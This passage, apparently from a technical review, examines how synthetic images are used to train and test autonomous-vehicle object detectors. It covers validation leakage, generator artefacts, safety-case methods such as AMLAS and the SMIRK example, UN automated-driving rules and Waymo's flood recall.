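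|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.8 |
| Whole training set regenerated, no targeting | 0.94 | 41.9 |
| Targeted, round one | 0.17 | 44.2 |
| Targeted, round three | 0.48 | 46.0 |

Targeted generation of training data improved detection of bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, the three classes with the fewest labels. Regenerating the whole training set barely helped with motorcycles and construction vehicles, and made bicycle detection worse.

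The agent's checks also help prevent incorrect labels. In a separate experiment, the agent planned all its edits in advance and got no feedback. In 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions, the image didn't change where the object should have appeared, but the program still accepted the edit. Labels for these missing objects would train a detector to report things that aren't there.

The main weakness is that the same 150 validation scenes both guided the generation and supplied the final score. The detector never trained on those scenes, but Yao and colleagues found where it failed on them and generated similar scenes for training. The agent also kept advice based on earlier validation scores. The detector therefore probably improved more on these scenes than it would on new ones.

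The score of 46.0 therefore probably overestimates performance on new scenes. The 4.1-point lead over untargeted regeneration is probably also too large, since that method did not use the validation results to choose its data. The size of the error is unknown, but Yao and colleagues could measure it by choosing targets from a held-back part of the 700 training scenes and using the validation scenes only for the final score.

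Training length is another problem. Every model trained for 24 epochs, but by round three each epoch contained 48% more frames than in real-only training. If every detector started from scratch, the extra frames could not explain the lead over untargeted regeneration, which had even longer epochs. But the paper's update formula starts from the previous round's detector. If training followed that formula, the final detector had much more training than either model it was compared with.

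### Adding synthetic data or replacing real data

Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, found that synthetic data was a poor substitute for real data. They studied event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of recording full images. CARLA imitates such a camera by comparing successive rendered frames. Tan and colleagues trained seven detectors for traffic at intersections, each on about 38 minutes of data, and varied how much of it was real:

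| Real share of training data | Average precision on validation set (about half synthetic) | Average precision on test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| 14% | 19.0 | 6.6 |
| 29% | 30.5 | 10.3 |
| 43% | 31.7 | 10.6 |
| 57% | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| 71% | 33.2 | 13.0 |
| 86% | 12.2 | 15.7 |

The detector trained only on synthetic data scored about a quarter as high on the test set as the one trained on 86% real data. Tan and colleagues describe the test set as fully real in one place and 53% real in another. The synthetic-only detector's low score suggests the test set was fully real, because the same detector did much better on the half-synthetic validation set.

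The validation scores were also misleading. The detector trained on 86% real data had the worst validation score of the seven but did best on the test set. A developer relying on validation scores would have chosen the one trained on 71% real data.

Because the total amount of data stayed the same, every minute of synthetic data replaced a minute of real data. The experiment shows that real data was more useful per minute than synthetic data, but it does not show that adding synthetic data to all the available real data would do harm. It also did not include a detector trained only on real data.

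*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) added synthetic images of rain, fog, snow and different seasons to a drone-detection training set that was about 5% real and otherwise synthetic. This made the set 38% larger, and average precision on one real dataset rose by 10 to 14 points for all seven detectors. When the new images instead replaced older synthetic ones, keeping the total the same, another detector showed no consistent benefit on public datasets, although it improved on average on the researchers' own recordings from fixed cameras. Some of the large gain may therefore have come from having more images and training steps. The real test sets also contained almost no visible rain, fog or falling snow, so the results don't show whether the synthetic weather helped in real bad weather.

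### Rare classes and real bad weather

The results for rare classes are more encouraging. *SynthDrive* (2025) added 20% synthetic data to nuScenes and reports that average precision rose by 2.1% overall and 4.0% for motorcycles. In a separate driving dataset, adding synthetic roadside signs and warning tripods raised average precision on rare classes by 3.5%. Extra data normally makes each epoch longer, so part of these gains may again come from longer training.

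*Gen-n-Val* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a set of everyday photographs with fewer than ten images for many rare classes. Adding about 60,000 synthetic objects improved average precision on rare classes by 5.1 points, and adding about 727,000, twelve times as many, improved it by 7.6.

For bad weather, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tested on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They converted clear photographs into these conditions and trained detectors on the results:

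| Added to clear real images | Average precision in real bad conditions |
|---|---|
| Simple filters, such as darkening, blur and drawn-on raindrops | 33.3 |
| Best generator | 33.9 |
| Real images of bad conditions | 39.1 |

The generator improved on simple filters by only about a tenth as much as real images did. Unprocessed CARLA images did worse than the filters, scoring 29.9 against 32.5 across all conditions, including clear weather. Adding images from one diffusion model lowered the CARLA score to 20.6.

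Shapiro and colleagues also trained a network to label every pixel. Training on both generated and filtered images raised its overlap score at night from 57.8 to 60.5, but filtered images alone raised it to 60.6. In fog, the score barely changed. In clear weather, it rose from 78.6 to 81.7, so synthetic hazards do not always make a network worse in ordinary scenes.

Lenhard and colleagues found a trade-off on a second real dataset of mostly ordinary scenes. The average miss rate fell from 9.8% to 5.4%, but the share of detections that were false rose from 2.6% to 4.6%. In a car, the same trade-off could mean fewer missed pedestrians but more needless braking.

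### Why the test needs a different generator

Mohamed and Huang's fog experiments show how misleading a test can be when it uses the same generator as the training. They trained detectors on clear images, on synthetic fog with 150 m visibility, or on synthetic fog of varied density. These are their average precision scores, without fine-tuning on real fog:

| Training images | Clear test images | Synthetic fog from the same generator (150 m) | Real fog |
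|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Fog, varied | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

On synthetic fog, the fog-trained detectors score 5.5 points higher than the one trained on clear images. In real fog they score slightly lower, and in clear weather they lose 2.7 to 4.2 points. All the scores in real fog are low, which could hide a small benefit. This is probably in part because those images came from a different country and camera. A developer who tested only on fog from the training generator would have reported a large improvement.

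One possible reason is that networks learn a generator's artefacts, the small traces it leaves in every image. Research on detecting AI-generated images shows how strong these traces can be. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a classifier trained to recognize one generator's scientific figures scored 97.57% on that generator but 28.40% on another. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that editing one region leaves traces across the whole image, and that classifiers respond to them instead of the edited content.

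If a developer uses an image editor to add debris to 5,000 road photographs and leaves another 5,000 unedited, a network trained on them can learn to identify debris by the traces the editor leaves. It will then do well on new images from the same editor but may miss a real tyre on the road. The classifiers in these studies were trained to look for such traces, so the results show that networks can use them but don't show whether road detectors usually do.

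Several rules follow for keeping training and testing separate:

- Divide the recordings, places and 3D object models between training and testing before generating anything. Otherwise, a foggy copy of a training street may end up in the test.
- Put some hazard-free training images through the same generator, so that its traces don't reveal which images contain a hazard.
- Use one set of scenes to decide what to generate, a second to choose settings such as the mix and the learning rate, and a third for the final score. The second and third should be real wherever possible.
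- If engineers use a failed test to generate training data, treat that test as part of the training set and replace it with a new one.
- Report results on ordinary scenes separately, including false detections, and compare models that had the same amount of training.
- Test with a generator that shares neither a model nor a formula with the one used for training. A retrained version of the same video model is not independent.

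Testing a detector on synthetic images from different software than its training images isn't necessarily an independent test. Both fog programs use the same formula for how fog fades an image, so a detector trained on fog from one would probably improve on fog from the other, even if it were no better in real fog. Mohamed and Huang also trained a detector on the older fog dataset, and it scored 6.0 in real fog, the same as a detector trained on the original clear images.

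## Using synthetic tests in a safety case

A car can be unsafe even if its detector passes a synthetic test from an independent generator. The test may leave out the hazard that matters, or the car may respond badly to water it has correctly detected. A safety case therefore splits a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe around standing water", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

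### From claim to evidence

For the standing-water example, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have identified the hazards | hazard analysis, incident records | a crash in muddy water, which nobody had listed |
| The test set covers them | share of the 1,024 combinations tested | no tests close to the 10 cm depth limit |
| The simulation is valid for this claim | paired real and simulated tests | real misses that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
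| The system passes | miss rates, stopping distances | a high miss rate in low sun |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | failure rates weighted by how common each condition is | heavy rain turns out to be twice as common as assumed |

All five claims have to hold. A million more simulated runs would strengthen the evidence that the system passes, but they would not show that simulated water resembles real water. The evidence also has to fit the claim, so tests that validate a simulator for stopping behind parked vans do little to show that it is valid for floods.

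Vague claims such as "the car handles floods" are hard to support or refute. A more specific claim is "Version 4.2 misses water deeper than 10 cm in at most 1% of daytime encounters." It specifies the software, the hazard, the conditions and the unit of measurement, so a test can prove it wrong.

### What the standards require of test data

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that ISO 21448 separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers first verify that the system meets its requirements in the known scenarios. They then validate it by looking for unknown scenarios and estimating how likely the system is to encounter one that makes it behave dangerously. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. Synthetic tests suit verification better because they mostly contain conditions that somebody has already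 listed.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats a dataset much like a safety-related part. Developers analyse how errors in the data could cause harm, set requirements for the data, check that the data meet them, and keep the dataset up to date. ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. A test case adds details such as the test's purpose, platform and expected result, so a flood scenario needs a pass/fail rule before it can be a test case.

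These standards leave it largely to developers to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives them a procedure with six stages:

1. Define which part of the system the safety case covers.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the machine-learning component.
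3. Specify, generate and check the data, in three separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the model and test it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that has not influenced training in any way.
6. Install it in the full system and test that system in its ODD.

Each stage after the first ends with an argument that its results are good enough. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, such as data requirements, test results and a log of known errors.

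### SMIRK, a complete published example

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published it with the code and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its ODD is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daytime weather, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The radar detects objects ahead, and SMIRK calculates whether the car will hit one within 4 seconds. If so, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects anything that looks too different from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Simple rules then check plausibility, for example by rejecting a pedestrian who appears to be in mid-air.

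The hazard analysis identified two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking.

Scripts generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so Borg and colleagues used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. Engineers who had not worked on the network ran the verification, with these results:

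| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the anomaly detector. The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed images of pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 m, where they are most dangerous.

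The last row of the table shows that SMIRK fails one of its requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test allowed 3%, so the full system passed with 2.3%.

The averages also obscure poor performance on one of the three verification figures, which were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images within 50 m, above the 7% limit. The anomaly detector probably classed his work clothes as anomalous because the training data contained only people in casual or business clothes. Borg and colleagues checked children separately as the most difficult group, but the miss rate for children was 0.8%, well within the limit.

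The misses also tend to cluster. Two or more occur in 2.3% of five-image sequences, compared with about 0.4% if they were scattered at random. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, so a single wrong rejection can last for the rest of the encounter. The miss rate per image is therefore a poor guide to how often the car would fail to brake.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations. The scenarios were meant to cover every pair of conditions, but 25 are too few. The six pedestrian figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. For example, the child never walks straight towards the car.

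SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and still hit the pedestrian in two. Both count as passes, because the rule only requires the system to start braking. In one, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had slowed only to 15.99 m/s when it hit. Braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have slowed it to about 3 m/s, so the brakes probably came on late. The reported delay was zero, but Borg and colleagues measured it from the radar's first warning, so it would not include any time lost before that warning.

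The simulator limits the evidence further. SMIRK scenes contain only scripted objects, so the tests for unnecessary braking have none of the clutter of a real roadside. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share a simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only a simulated car, so it doesn't have to show that the simulation matches reality.

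### How validation error enters the claim

A safety case for a real car does have to show this, and the size of the mismatch limits what a good synthetic result can prove. Suppose every real scene has a synthetic twin. Whenever the system misses a real object, it either misses the synthetic twin too or detects it. The first case can't happen more often than synthetic misses do overall, so

real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + rate of real misses whose twin the system detects

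The last term is the validation error. In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the system missed 15 real objects but detected their synthetic twins, so the validation error is 7.5%. If the system misses 1% of objects in a new synthetic test, the results support a claim that it misses at most 8.5% of real objects. If it misses none, that limit is still 7.5%.

These figures ignore sampling error. If the 1% comes from 100 misses in 10,000 independent scenes, the upper limits are about 1.2% for the synthetic miss rate and 12.1% for the validation error. Testers can then claim with 95% confidence only that the real miss rate is below about 13.3%, the sum of the two. More synthetic scenes would barely lower this bound, because nearly all of it comes from the validation error, which is estimated from the 200 pairs.

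The calculation also assumes that the pairs are representative of the new scenes. This is doubtful here, because the system missed 10% of the synthetic objects in the pairs but only 1% in the new test. The new scenes are apparently much easier, or at least different, so the validation error may also differ.

Suppose a developer wants to claim a real miss rate of at most 1% and allows 0.5% for each term. With 95% confidence overall, this takes 736 pairs without a miss that occurs only in the real scene, plus 736 synthetic scenes without a miss. But 299 real encounters without a miss would support the same claim directly. The method therefore saves no real testing if all the pairs have to come from the same kind of scene as the claim.

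Simulation helps when developers can justify applying the validation error from scenes they can record to scenes they can't, such as from water 8 cm deep to water 20 cm deep. They have to justify this with physics and tests at several depths, because the formula doesn't establish it. They also need to do a separate calculation of the same kind for false detections, since a simulator that reproduces misses well may still reproduce unnecessary braking badly.

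### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of two documents with different legal effects:

- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for national law. Participating countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so has to explain why in writing, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes.
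- UN Regulation No. 185 sets rules for approving vehicles in countries that recognize one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

Manufacturers of driverless cars need an audited safety management system and must show that the cars drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must submit a safety case with evidence from virtual tests, track tests and real roads, and keep monitoring the cars after deployment.

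Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an amendment, proposed on 10 June, that requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain (the programs behind a virtual test, such as the sensor models and the vehicle physics). For a flood simulator, a manufacturer might document that developers have compared its lidar data with real data only for still, clear water up to 8 cm deep. An assessor could then reject a claim about muddy water 50 cm deep without rerunning any tests.

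Assessors may also vary the manufacturer's scenarios to check that the evidence is representative, according to a related text on GlobalAutoRegs. The variations can go up to the limits of the ODD or beyond, which makes it harder to tune a system to a fixed list of tests. But they must stay within what the toolchain can simulate, so this check cannot expose hazards that the simulator cannot produce.

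The rules set few fixed pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Japanese co-chair of the working group said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the draft has no single performance threshold. Whether a validation error of 7.5% is acceptable will therefore probably depend on the claim and the assessor. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets Regulation No. 185 as requiring coverage metrics and targets for the ODD, but Foretellix sells software that measures coverage.

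Some details are unsettled. In September, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and in October Japan proposed a way to deal with end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN members may adopt a guidance document in March 2027. The European Union's own regulation for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already includes criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains.

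### Rail, medical devices and aviation

In rail and medicine, the evidence required for a simulation depends on what could go wrong if it is inaccurate. Under a European rail document described in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, developers should state the purpose of each simulation, set a target level of credibility based on the possible consequences and the complexity of the system, and compare the result with the target. CEN (2022), an earlier technical report from the European standards body, distinguishes checking that a program solves its equations correctly from checking that those equations describe the real system. A flood simulator that models all water as a flat mirror could pass the first check and still misrepresent real floodwater.

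The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computer models for medical devices accounts for how much a decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It covers physics-based models, not models learned from data, so it would not apply to an image generator like the one in RadEdit. In aviation, EASA focuses on the data, which must be complete and representative of the operational design domain (ODD).

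The rail and medical approach would also work for cars. If a simulator only helps engineers choose which floods to stage on a test track, an error wastes some track time. If it provides the only evidence that a car stops for deep water, the same error could kill someone, so the simulator needs much stronger validation.

### Waymo's flood recall

A safety case needs separate claims for detection and behaviour. On 20 April 2026, ten weeks after Waymo published its generated flood videos, one of its cars in San Antonio detected floodwater and slowed down, but still drove into it.

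On 1 May, Waymo reported the resulting recall of 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways", according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The claim that the car stops for deep water could therefore have been false even if the car detected the water.

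The mention of higher-speed roads is a reason to test water and speed together, since a test set could include deep water and high speeds without ever combining them. The speed limit in San Antonio, about 64 km/h, was close to the highest speed in the standing-water example, at which the car needs the longest distance to stop. These details don't show which floods Waymo had simulated or how its software performed in them.

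Waymo's interim remedy consisted of updated maps and the restrictions it had imposed on the day of the incident. On 11 May the permanent remedy was still under development, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

The interim remedy is to keep cars away from floods, so the safety case depends less on how they respond to water and more on weather forecasts, maps and how quickly Waymo can withdraw its fleet. It needs evidence for each of these. Waymo's precautions did not keep every car out of floodwater in November, when some got stuck in San Francisco.

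Waymo has had other recalls since. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (WFTV, 2026) describes a June recall, over cars that drove past ramp-closure signs, as the company's fourth in 28 months. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more, covering all 4,488 vehicles. Cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and one of the two problems had no fix yet.

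### Revising the safety case after an incident

The June and November recalls both involved cars entering closed parts of a motorway. After such an incident, "road closed to traffic" is a better entry for the developer's hazard list than "ramp-closure sign", because it leads testers to include cones, barriers, parked police cars and officers waving traffic away, as well as signs.

Not every incident means that the hazard list is incomplete. What needs revising depends on what the investigation finds:

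| Finding | What developers should revise |
|---|---|
| Nobody had listed the condition | the hazard list, and then the coverage figure, which falls when the list grows |
| The system had passed simulated tests of the condition | the validity claim or the pass/fail rule |
| The system had failed those tests, but developers considered the condition rare enough to accept | the estimate of how often it occurs |
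| The car was outside its ODD | the way the car recognizes the limits of its ODD |

Developers can tell a bad simulation from a bad pass/fail rule by rebuilding the scene of a real failure and running the software version that was in the car. Suppose a real car detected a flood, slowed down and drove in. If the simulated car does the same, the simulator has reproduced the failure, and the problem was a pass/fail rule that checked only for detection. If the simulated car stops, something in the simulation is wrong or missing, such as the way the water reflects laser pulses. Developers should then withdraw the claim that the simulation is valid for similar floods until they find the cause, including for tests the system has already passed.

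The rebuilt scene also provides a new real-synthetic pair, which belongs in a separate set of known failures that every new software version has to pass. Developers chose this pair because the system failed, so adding it to the 200 pairs and recalculating the validation error would bias the estimate.

Developers can use incident rates to test the safety case as a whole. Suppose the case includes the claim that a car drives into deep water in at most 1 in 1,000 flood encounters, and the fleet has 2,000 such encounters in a year. If the claim were true, the expected number of incidents would be at most two, and the probability of seven or more would be at most about 0.5%. Seven incidents would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. This calculation requires a count of all flood encounters, including the uneventful ones, which developers often don't record.

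Crashes are too rare to be the only warning, so developers also monitor near misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on such indicators, using recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

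These indicators work poorly for perception errors that do no harm. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the car's object list shows an empty road and no near miss. To find such cases, developers can run a slower, more accurate detector on the stored sensor data and have people check the scenes where the two detectors disagree, although this won't reveal a pedestrian whom both miss.
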